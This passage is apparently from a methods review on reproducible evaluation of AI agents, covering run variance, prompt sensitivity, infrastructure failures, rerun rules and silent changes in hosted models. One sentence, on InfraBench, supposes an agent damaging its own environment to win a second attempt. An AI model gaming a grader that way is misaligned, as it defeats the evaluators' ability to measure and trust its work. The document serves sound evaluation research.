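Researchers should also report how large a difference is compared with the variation users will see. In the flight-delay study, the larger model's lead over the smaller one was 7.1 standard errors, so it was almost certainly real. But the lead was only 0.87 of the standard deviation between runs, and 0.44 on flights from the following year, so the smaller model still won many one-run comparisons. Adding runs shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation. For pass/fail tasks, the plainest effect size is the number of tasks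 gained and the number lost. Users who read that a new agent gained 40 tasks and lost 20 can tell that it will break some things that used to work.

Rankings of many models also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce four or five falsely significant differences on average. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for these tests, reanalyses a public comparison of models. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Some benchmark creators now leave the order of such models undecided, as the *EvoWeb* team does for its top two, Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

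### Runs made on one afternoon

Ten runs made on one afternoon share the provider's conditions at the time, such as server load, hardware and the version of the model behind the name. The spread among them measures how much the results vary under those conditions, but gives little indication of how far the score will be from one that another team gets six months later.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that s is 1.5 points within a day and that the agent's true score also varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of ten runs on one day then has a standard error of √(1² + 1.5² / 10), or 1.1 points, but an estimate based only on the spread of those runs would be about 0.5. One run on each of ten days would reduce the standard error to 0.6 at the same cost.

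When comparing two agents, it helps to alternate their runs so that a change at the provider affects both. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their two models on consecutive days, so they could not rule out a change in between. However, the first and second halves of the larger model's runs had the same average to four decimal places, and an earlier, smaller experiment with overlapping runs of the two models found a similar gain. These checks don't address changes over months, which nothing done in advance can rule out for hosted models. The practical answer is to record the dates of all runs and present the interval as holding for that period.

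### Does the prompt matter more than repeating?

Some evidence suggests that repeated runs are a poor use of money. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which require a model to call the right functions with the right arguments. Across ten identical runs at temperature 0, results changed on only one task for the smaller Llama model, three for the larger and four for Gemini.

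The researchers then changed the prompt in four ways that kept its meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a line telling the model to use the tools when needed. They report that these changes moved results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning did, and they advise using the budget for prompt variants, more tasks or checks of the scoring instead of repeats.

Those ratios compare two different quantities. The prompt figure is the standard deviation of the change on individual tasks, while the rerun figure is the standard deviation of the change in the whole score. An average over 150 independent tasks varies about 12 times less than a single task does (√150), so most of the ratio comes from the averaging. The paper's appendix also gives the rerun variation for individual tasks, and warns that it is on a different scale from the whole-score figures. Using it puts both sides on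 the same footing:

| Model | Change from a new prompt, per task, in points | Change from rerunning, per task, in points | Ratio on the same scale | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 to 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 | 11 | 2 | 16 |

The average scores are consistent with this. Across the four prompts, accuracy changed by only 0.1 points for the larger Llama model and by about 2 points for the other two models. For Gemini and the smaller Llama, rewording the prompt still changed which tasks the model got right more than rerunning it did, so the finding holds in a weaker form.

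Chen and colleagues say that this finding should not be extended to agents whose errors come from the state of their environment or from long planning, and the existing measurements support that caution. A function call is one short answer, so near-ties have few chances to change the outcome. Rescaled to 150 tasks, the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for coding agents at temperature 0 are between 1.8 and 3.3 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 for the function calls. Repeats therefore matter much more for coding agents.

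Less is known about how rewording a prompt affects agents. Jarmak reviews studies of prompt format and finds large effects, including a median spread of 7.5 points in accuracy across 53 tasks, but nearly all of those tasks were classification or short questions. An agent reads thousands of tokens of files and error messages after the prompt, which might weaken the effect of a small change in wording or amplify it.

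A team can measure how much prompt wording affects its own agent by writing three or four versions of the instructions and running each several times. If the versions' average results differ by more than the variation between runs would explain, the wording matters, and a claim about the agent should rest on all the versions. If a team can do only nine runs, running three prompts three times each is a reasonable compromise, because it still averages out variation between runs and guards against a result that depends on one phrase.

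### Cheaper designs

Researchers can estimate the formula's standard deviation, s, from pilot runs. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many teams do in their whole study. Relying on five is risky because the true standard deviation could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, and the required number of runs depends on its square.

On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, two runs can estimate s, the standard deviation of the score between runs, nearly as well as 20 runs can. If D is the number of tasks whose result changed between the two runs, then s is approximately √(D / 2) / N, where N is the number of tasks. The two Qwen3.7 Max runs differed on 53 of 500 tasks, so s is about 1.0 points, and a study would need about 17 runs of each agent to detect a 1-point gain. This estimate of s is fairly precise because it uses every task, but it misses anything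 that shifts a whole run at once.

Using fewer tasks also saves money. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) describes a method for developers who want to test each change to an agent without paying for a full benchmark. The method starts from the published results of DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 tasks and four trials of each task for every configuration of model and effort setting. For each task, it repeatedly picks one of the four trials at random for each configuration and calculates how well these single results track the configurations' full scores. It then selects the most informative tasks that fit a budget in dollars.

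Few tasks were informative on one attempt. Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the full score in 95% of the random draws. That count uses partial credit, which is the share of the required new tests that an agent's program passes. With pass or fail scoring, only 11 tasks reached that level. Partial credit therefore improves precision with little extra effort wherever the tests allow it, although a program that passes 80% of the tests may still be useless.

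Conn used the method to revise the instructions of an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Thirteen evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The final version cost $1.75 to run, 58% less than the original's $4.18, and a drop that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). The agent's score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but a gain of about 6 points was too small for the design to distinguish from chance (p = 0.33).

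The method suits quick decisions during development, which is all Conn claims for it. For a published result, the informative tasks may not reveal the effect of a small change to one agent, because they are the tasks that separate strong configurations from weak ones across many models. A developer who evaluates thirteen times on the same few tasks is also likely to end up with instructions fitted to those tasks. A final comparison on the full benchmark, or on tasks the developer has not used, would address both problems.

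A team can also decide the number of runs as it goes, but checking for significance after each run and stopping at the first significant result makes false alarms more likely. Five such checks at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 14% of the time. It is safer to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever the result. For example, a team could start with five runs and continue until the confidence interval extends no more than 1 point on either side of the estimate, up to a maximum fixed in advance. If the team reaches the maximum first, it should report the smallest difference it could have detected, and not that the agents are equal.

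### Repeated labels and majority votes

When a model labels data or judges answers, taking a majority vote over several requests can make the results more reproducible. Suppose the model labels a commit message "bug fix" 80% of the time. If two researchers each send one request, their labels agree 68% of the time. If each takes the majority of five requests, their labels agree 89% of the time, because the majority is "bug fix" in 94% of cases.

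Voting makes a label more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. If a model wrongly labels a message "bug fix" on 80% of requests, a single request gives the right label 20% of the time, and a majority vote of five gives it only 6% of the time. Voting also helps little when the model is nearly undecided, since a label with a 55% chance on one request wins a vote of five only 59% of the time. Keeping the vote counts lets researchers have a person check the close results.

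Votes from different models can correct errors that one model would repeat every time. Baltes and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues in which three models of similar size labelled reviews of mobile apps. The researchers accepted a label only if more than half of the models chose it, and this voting did slightly better than the best single model. If all three models disagree, the item gets no label, so researchers have to decide beforehand how to handle such items.

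Agreement between models is also a rough guide to how far they can be trusted. Ahmed and colleagues compared six models on ten labelling tasks from software engineering. Where the models agreed with one another, they tended to agree with people too, and they did badly on tasks where people disagreed with one another. Models can make the same mistake, however, so studies still need a sample labelled by people.

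A judge adds its own variation to a benchmark score. Having it score the same program five times reduces that variation, but not the variation between the agent's runs. If judging costs much less than running the agent, a few judgments per program add little to the total cost. The choice of judge is usually the larger risk. When *EvoWeb* replaced its judge with models from three other companies, the scores shifted, and each replacement reversed the order of two or three of the 28 pairs of models compared. All of the reversals were among three models whose scores were within 0.015 of one another.

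## Infrastructure failures and rules for rerunning

The calculations so far assume that every trial ends in a pass or a fail. Some trials end in neither, because a server stops responding or the test machine runs out of memory before the agent finishes. The rate of these infrastructure failures varies widely between studies. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much written instructions help agents, 78 of 9,396 trials (0.8%) ended without a score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excluded about 27% of the trials in an analysis of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The treatment of lost trials hardly matters at 0.8%, but at 27% it can affect the results more than the choice of agent does.

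### How a fault becomes a wrong answer

An agent usually works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, which the test machine starts from a stored copy known as an image. The agent's requests go to a model provider, and when the agent stops, a program called the grader tests its work. Each part can fail:

| Fault | What happens | How it can look like a wrong answer |
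|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The provider refuses requests above a set number per minute | The harness gives up and submits an empty answer |
| Provider outage | Requests fail or hang | The grader tests a half-finished program |
| Expired credentials | The provider rejects every later request | All remaining trials end within seconds, with no work done |
| Container crash | The agent's environment stops | The agent's edits disappear and the tests fail |
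| Memory limit | The machine kills whatever exceeds its allowance | A correct program dies while building or testing |
| Failed image download | The container never starts, or starts incomplete | The agent has nothing to work on |
| Broken grader | The tests crash, or depend on something that has changed | A correct solution fails |

If a harness records a pass when the tests succeed and a fail otherwise, a trial stopped by an infrastructure failure gets a zero, the same score as a bad solution.

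*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) lists the incidents that spoiled its trials. In the first run, 30 trials that ended in a connection error were counted as failures. Later the simulator's vision service went offline, the agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the answer wrong. That fault was harder to catch because the agent had given an answer. The researchers now treat any trial with a connection error from the vision service as inconclusive, even if the agent succeeded.

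In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), agents develop skills for robots over many rounds. At about 03:50 one morning, a credentials problem caused every session to start failing within seconds with an authorisation error. The software kept running and recorded each empty result as a round in which the agent had found no improvement. A little over two hours later, the operator voided those rounds, before seeing the exam score of the campaign that had lost the most.

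Faults can also be mistaken for differences in quality. Epoch AI compared companies that host the same open-weight models. It retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. Some hosts scored much lower than others, partly because they refused requests over a rate limit or cut replies short. The rule suited that comparison because Epoch AI also wanted to measure hosts' errors. For the scores on its benchmarking site, it resolves errors first, except in extreme cases.

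In other cases the test environment itself is defective. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier revision of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the company Z.ai made repairs to the environments, including installing a utility whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reports that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

A broken grader can also pass bad work. On one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, a faulty build left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, and it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. The pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the repair. Researchers who look for faults only among failed trials will miss this kind of fault.

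### Missing decisions in MANGO Arena

In a long simulation, an infrastructure fault can be mistaken for the agent's behaviour. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated supply chain, with one agent each for a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier. In every period, each agent decides how much to order or produce. The study measured the bullwhip effect, in which small swings in customer demand become large swings in orders further up the chain. It also counted attempts to break the rules, such as ordering more than the company could afford.

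Each model made 288 decisions. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's calls and 8 of GPT-6 Luna's failed. The software treated a failed call as "no valid order", so the company ordered nothing that period and the log showed a rule violation.

The failed calls therefore inflated both the order variance and the violation count. A company that orders 12 units in each of 12 periods has an order variance of 0, and one lost call raises it to 11. DeepSeek had 22 false violations in the first round and one real violation in the second, which counted failed calls separately.

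Luna's calls failed because they hit a limit of 20 requests per minute, and the failures stopped once the software kept below it. DeepSeek's calls failed because its answers hit a cap of 4,000 tokens. After Amar raised the cap to 12,000, seven calls still failed because the model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. These seven are hard to classify. They look like the model's own failures because no server broke down, but the researcher chose the cap. Amar therefore reports what the agents decided and, separately, how often they never reached a decision.

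Infrastructure failures can also be blamed for results they did not cause. An earlier draft of the paper attributed Luna's first-round results to failed calls. But in the games where a fire shut down the supplier, none of Luna's calls failed in either round, and repeating a game with the same demand still changed the supplier's bullwhip ratio from 8.0 to 134.2. That difference came from ordinary sampling variation, which the supply chain amplified.

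### One run, several scores

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks, solves 200, fails 250 and loses 50 to infrastructure failures. The score depends on what the researchers do with the 50:

| Treatment of the 50 lost trials | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 200 / 500 | 40.0% |
| Leave them out | 200 / 450 | 44.4% |
| Rerun them, and 20% pass | 210 / 500 | 42.0% |
| Rerun them, and all pass | 250 / 500 | 50.0% |

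Counting the lost trials as failures means assuming that the agent would have solved none of them. Leaving them out means assuming that it would have solved them as often as the others. At 44.4%, it would have solved about 22 of the 50, for a total of 222 out of 500, which is still 44.4%. The second assumption will often make the agent's success rate too high, because hard tasks tend to take longer, and a longer trial has more time in which something can break. The 20% in the third row is a guess at the success rate on the lost trials if they were harder than the rest.

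Without reruns, the true score could be anywhere from 40% to 50%. The width of that range equals the share of trials lost, so readers can calculate it for any study that reports that share. For *SkillsBench* it is 0.8 percentage points, which is negligible compared with the 16-point difference between agents with and without the written instructions. For an agent that lost 27% of its trials, it would be 27 points.

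Lost trials can also change which of two agents scores higher. If a second agent loses no trials and solves 215 of the 500 tasks, its score of 43.0% is higher than the first agent's if lost trials count as failures, and lower if the researchers exclude them. A fair comparison would use only the 450 tasks that both agents completed. *OptiArena* (2026), which tests whether models can improve game-playing programs, applies this idea to whole games. If a defect forces the researchers to drop a game, they drop it for every model and report the removal.

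Rerunning can't clear faults that recur every time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified for 477 of the 500 tasks, because solutions to the other 23 could not run on the company's infrastructure. OpenAI lists the 23 and gives a score of 52.1% if they are counted as failures. If the model had solved all 23, the score would have been 56.7%.

The number of tasks behind a SWE-bench Verified score has since varied, so two scores may cover different tasks. OpenAI also used 477 tasks for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, leaving 484.

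Researchers can find such tasks in advance by running each task's reference solution, the known correct answer supplied with it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for dozens of benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. On SWE-bench Verified, the reference solutions to four tasks failed because of data or infrastructure errors. An agent's correct fix for one of those tasks could also fail in the same set-up.

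### How reruns raise a score

Rerunning lost trials is safe only if the agent's result played no part in deciding which trials to rerun. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving any task on any attempt, and the team gives every failed task one more try. The expected score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%, although the agent is no better. The 64% is its pass@2, the chance of at least one success in two attempts, and reporting it as pass@1 would be wrong.

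Few teams would rerun every failure, but it is easy to rerun only the failures that look suspicious. A team might check its 300 failed trials for signs of technical trouble, find them in 30, and rerun those. If the trouble didn't cause the failures, about 12 of the reruns will pass, and the score will rise from 40.0% to 42.4%. The 200 passing trials probably contain similar signs, but nobody checked them. Any test for infrastructure trouble has to cover both passing and failing trials, as the robot study's rule about its vision service does.

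Exclusions can have the same one-sided effect. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) uses a simulated user to answer the agent's questions, and an audit of 1,910 exchanges found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions were wrong. The study excludes a trial for a wrong answer only if that answer could have changed the result on a criterion that the trial failed. This rule protects agents from unfair failures, but it keeps the passes, so it can raise a score but never lower it.

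A subtler bias comes from differences in trial length. Suppose half of all attempts at a task succeed within one hour, the other half fail after five, and every hour carries a 5% risk of interruption. Interruptions then affect 5% of the successful attempts and 23% of the failing ones. If the team replaces interrupted trials until each has run to the end, the measured pass rate is 55%, although the true rate is 50%.

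*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) describes this bias and tries to avoid it by having the agents play 25 games as a block. If a technical failure permanently ends any game, the researchers discard the whole block and start again. They did this once, after a machine restarted.

The rule stops researchers from choosing which games to replay, but it doesn't remove the bias. A block counts only if all 25 games ran without interruption, so the results still favor short games. If interruptions strike each game independently, the expected score is the same as when the team replaces single games, 55% in the example above. It helps more that the agent continues the same game from where it stopped when an interruption is recoverable, because this keeps slow and struggling attempts in the results.

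### Where published rules disagree

Published rules generally don't allow reruns for wrong answers, and most don't count a provider's outage against the model. They differ most on timeouts. The clock runs while the agent reasons, while its commands execute and while the provider processes its requests, so an agent can run out of time because it chose a slow method or because the provider was slow.

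Shi and colleagues use Harbor, a program for running agents on many benchmarks, and have published one of the more detailed rules for rerunning trials. They rerun a trial after rejected credentials, a temporary outage, a burst of rate limiting, a container that failed to start, a failed image download, or a grader that crashed because an outside resource was unavailable. They don't rerun it if the agent ran out of time, reached its output or context limit because of its own behavior, or refused the task. In unclear cases, someone reads the trial's record and notes the decision.

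*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reruns a trial without scoring it only if the set-up fails before the agent starts work. Its agents have full control of the broken computer systems they repair, so they can easily cause damage that looks like a technical fault. Once an agent has started, the grader tests the system as the agent left it, even after a timeout or a crash. If the system is too damaged to test, the trial scores zero. This stops an agent from getting a second chance by wrecking its own environment, but it also appears to penalise the agent for a provider outage partway through the trial.

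In their analysis of why agents fail, Buchanan and colleagues kept only passes, completed wrong answers and timeouts. The 27% comes from filtering out everything else. This kind of filter also removes errors that nobody anticipated, including any that the agent caused, whereas Shi and colleagues' approach leaves such cases for a person to check. When a trial timed out, the grader still tested the agent's work, and 11.8% of these trials passed. A harness that gave every timeout a zero without running the grader would have counted these passes as failures.

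Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *HippoCamp*, a benchmark of questions about the files on a person's computer. They rerun hard timeouts, empty answers and output that their software can't parse, but never wrong answers. Suppose that 40% of an agent's attempts pass, 40% are wrong and 20% time out with nothing usable. The agent scores 40% under Shi and colleagues' rule, but 50% if the researchers rerun each timeout until the agent finishes.

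*Group of Skills* (Zeng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counts timeouts as failures and excludes infrastructure failures without estimating what those runs would have scored. It also publishes the numbers of attempted and valid runs, so readers can apply a different rule. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of models that operate particle physics software, repeats trials after timeouts and missing responses, but it scores a malformed file from a completed call as a failure. This seems a better rule for malformed output than *HippoCamp*'s, because a model that returned a bad reply has already had its attempt, unlike one whose reply never arrived.

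| Rules of | Timeout | Provider or test machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Counts as the agent's result | Rerun |
| Gao and colleagues | Grader tests what the agent left | Rerun only if the fault came before the agent started |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Grader tests what the agent left | Left out |
| Yang and colleagues | Rerun | Rerun if the answer is empty or unparseable |
| Zeng and colleagues | Failure | Left out |
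| *HEPToolBench* | Rerun | Rerun |
| *SkillsBench* | Failure if no score results | Failure if no score results |

Some studies are more reluctant to drop or repeat trials. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) keeps every error in the total and lists the errors in a table. Five tasks timed out during testing under both harnesses it compared, so they lower both scores without changing the gap. *AgentS4D* (2026), which tests agents for unsafe behaviour, does not retry trials automatically, so that refusals and unsafe outcomes stay in the results. This makes sense for a safety test because a retry could replace the event the researchers were looking for. Trials that ended in an error can still run again, because a resumed batch reuses only records with no error and a conclusive safety verdict.

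For most coding benchmarks, the most defensible rule is to grade whatever the agent has produced when its time runs out, and to keep that result unless the trial spent more than a preset share of its time waiting for the provider. Applying this rule requires a harness that logs the waiting time.

Even with a consistent rule, the choice of time limit affects the score. Over half of failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times the standard limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another, but the longer limit closed the gap. Rerunning under the same limit would not have shown that the slower harness mostly needed more time.

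### When the memory limit is part of the test

Memory limits raise the same difficulty as time limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's first set-up treated these amounts as both guaranteed minimums and hard limits, so the machine killed any container that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The scores also differed from those on the official leaderboard, which runs on machines that let containers exceed their limits briefly.

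Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict one to no limit at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | Change within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the specified memory prevented crashes but hardly changed the score. Most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve the task. This supports the suspicion that lost trials would have passed less often than the rest, at least when memory is the cause, and it is a reason to keep them in the total.

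Beyond that point, the extra resources began to help agents solve tasks. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every trial that avoided an error this way had passed, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes the remainder to approaches that work only with ample resources, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

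One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models first install the usual data science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. The crash looks like an infrastructure failure in the log, but it results from the agent's choice of method. A benchmark's creators need to decide whether the memory limit is part of the test, and therefore whether such a crash should count as the agent's failure.

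Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher ceiling, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. A ceiling of three times the specification worked for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other benchmarks will need other figures. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Buchanan and colleagues instead base limits on the reference solution. They raised limits that were too tight to at least 1.5 times what the solution and the grader need.

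The same finding limits what a rerun may change. A team that reruns a crashed trial on a larger machine gives the agent an easier test, and only on the tasks where a trial crashed.

### A procedure to fix before the run

1. Write down which events count as infrastructure failures, which count as the agent's results, and what happens to timeouts. Then run the reference solution to every task on the machines that the study will use. Repair the tasks where it fails, or drop them for all agents.

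2. Set the harness to log why each trial ended, with the error message, the time spent waiting for the provider and the length of the last reply. If a study's published code lacks error handling, a second team can't tell which zeros were wrong answers. The harness should also stop launching trials when the provider goes down. *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of agents, pauses the remaining launches during an outage.

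3. Resume an interrupted trial from its last saved step where possible. For a coding agent, the harness has to save the state of the container as well as the conversation, or the agent will continue with files that no longer match what it remembers. If only the grader failed, rerun only the grader. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write tools that look for bugs in code, reuses the program that the agent has already written.

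4. If a trial can't resume, start it again with the same model version, prompt, time limit and machine resources, and cap the number of attempts. *CheckerBench* allows two extra attempts after an infrastructure failure. They belong to the original trial and don't count as additional repeated runs, and a later success never replaces a valid failure.

5. Keep the record of the lost trial, mark it as replaced and link it to its replacement. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, the operator moved the voided rounds aside without deleting them, so another researcher could check whether the authorisation error really explained them.

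6. Report the counts for each agent. If one combination of agent and task keeps failing, say so, as *SkillBuffBench* (2026) does by marking such results "not comparable". Suppose that 450 of the 500 trials in the earlier example finished at the first attempt, 38 finished after a rerun and 12 never did. If 8 of the 38 passed, the paper can report a score of 41.6%, with the 12 unresolved trials counted as failures, and add that it would be 44.0% if all 12 had passed.

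## Changes in hosted models and the loss of old versions

Rerunning a lost trial is fair only if the model has not changed since the first attempt. With a hosted model, the researcher can send the same model name but has to trust the provider to run the same model. Four kinds of change can happen between two requests, and some are much easier to detect than others.

| Change | What a researcher can see |
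|---|---|
| The provider points an alias at a newer model | The new name in the response or the provider's changelog, for those who look |
| The provider changes the hardware or software behind a fixed name | Usually nothing, unless the provider announces it |
| The maker of a harness changes its defaults or built-in instructions | A new version number, and sometimes a release note |
| The provider retires the model | Advance notice, then an error |

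A script stops working when the model it calls is retired, but after any of the other changes it still runs and returns a score, and nothing in the score shows that anything changed.

### Names that move

OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` gives developers a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new versions of it on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026, so a study that used the alias from early May to mid-August could have tested four models. The alias's definition also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. Aliases that include a version number can change too. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on March 3 and pointed it at a different model 13 days later.

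Researchers used to recognise a snapshot by the date in its name, but many new names have no date. In October 2026, OpenAI's API reference listed `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` beside `gpt-5.5`, but only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. Requests for `gpt-5.6` go to one of these, `gpt-5.6-sol`. Anthropic's identifiers have had no dates since Claude Opus 4.6. An undated name may still refer to a fixed snapshot, but researchers have to confirm that in the provider's documentation.

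A request can also reach a different model because of its content. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automated monitors detect signs of suspicious activity, OpenAI sends high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expects this to affect a very small share of traffic. The share could be much larger in a study of finding and exploiting security holes, and the paper would then report results from two models under one name. The API request logs show which model responded.

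### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known measurements of how a new model version can affect a study come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The paper compares the responses of the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the same prompts, at a temperature of 0.1. The results show the differences a researcher could have seen by using an alias and repeating a study three months later. They don't show that a single snapshot changes over time, because the comparison was between fixed versions.

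For the programming test, the researchers took 50 recent easy problems from LeetCode, asked the models for code only, and submitted each response unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's responses in March and 10% in June. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 22% to 2%. The June versions put formatting marks around their code, like those chat windows use to display it, and the judge couldn't run the result.

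After the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, GPT-4's share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. That rise, from 26 solutions to 35 on 50 problems, is small enough to be chance, but the fall from 26 accepted responses to 5 is too large for that.

GPT-4 also seemed to get worse at telling prime numbers from composite ones between March and June, with accuracy on 1,000 numbers falling from 84% to 51%. Its answers averaged about 640 characters in March and about four in June, when it no longer followed the instruction to think step by step.

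Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied to an earlier version of the paper, which had tested only prime numbers and counted code as correct only if it ran unedited. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite". Testing only primes had therefore made a change in the model's usual answer look like a large loss of ability. They argue that a model gets its abilities from its long initial training, which providers don't repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning done later mostly changes how it behaves. In their view, the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability.

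That explanation fits the code results well, but it fits the later prime-number results less well, because a model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on a balanced set, and the March version scored 84%. The choice of numbers probably accounts for the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every composite with a factor below 30, whereas Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random, and most random composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model may have recognized composites with small factors and guessed at the rest.

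For a team repeating a study, it matters little whether the model's ability or its behaviour changed, because a scoring script that expected bare code would have reported 10% either way. A change in formatting also helped raise a score when the researchers ran GPT-4 as an agent in LangChain, a popular software framework. GPT-4 answered 1.2% of a set of research questions correctly in March and 37.8% in June, partly because the March version often did not follow the answer format that the framework required.

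The researchers also checked how much of the change was due to chance. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%.

Nobody can now repeat Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison, because the shutdown dates OpenAI announced for all four model snapshots have passed, the last on October 23, 2026. The researchers published every response, however, so another team can still check the scoring.

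### Faults behind an unchanged name

A snapshot fixes the model's parameters, but its answers also depend on the servers that run it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the model names stayed the same.

The routing fault began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next requests were likely to go there too.

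Another fault came from a wrong setting on some servers that use Google's AI chips. From August 25, the model sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors.

The hardest fault to find was a compiler bug affecting a shortcut for picking the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, the bug made the shortcut return completely wrong tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on.

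Anthropic began its investigation only in late August, after users complained. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A research team would have been even less likely to notice. Suppose a team ran 500 trials during the worst hour, 16% of them went to the wrong servers, and those 80 trials passed 50% of the time instead of 60%. The team would lose eight passes, or 1.6 percentage points, about the normal difference between two runs of a coding agent.

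The investigation also turned up an older problem that is relevant to studies run at temperature 0. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its software for the same Google chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at that setting, when it should have chosen it. Anthropic worked around the problem at the time, and in the 2025 repair it replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method. Anthropic notes that this may slightly change which tokens fall inside the top-p limit. The repaired servers therefore don't sample quite as they did before the faults.

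Providers also make deliberate changes. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking its server software, and said that the model's weights (its parameters) had not changed. On March 13 it repaired the part of GPT-5.4 that reads images and told developers that some results might improve. On May 29 it began keeping cached prompts for 24 hours by default for most customers. OpenAI's undated investigation *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* reports that engineers tested the hardware behind the company's coding agent, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them.

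### What the promises cover

OpenAI promises that its dated versions stay stable. Anthropic states that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that it holds its different kinds of hardware to strict standards of equivalence. None of the events above shows that either company deliberately broke these commitments, which concern which model answers and what the provider intends. The provider can still change kernels, caching and hardware, any of which can affect which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and faults can still occur.

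Researchers can reasonably expect a snapshot of a hosted model to keep the same weights from month to month, but not to produce identical text or run under the same conditions throughout a study.

### When the coding tool changes

The maker of a commercial coding agent can also change its harness. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

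| Dates in 2026 | Change in Claude Code | Models |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | After an hour's idleness, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
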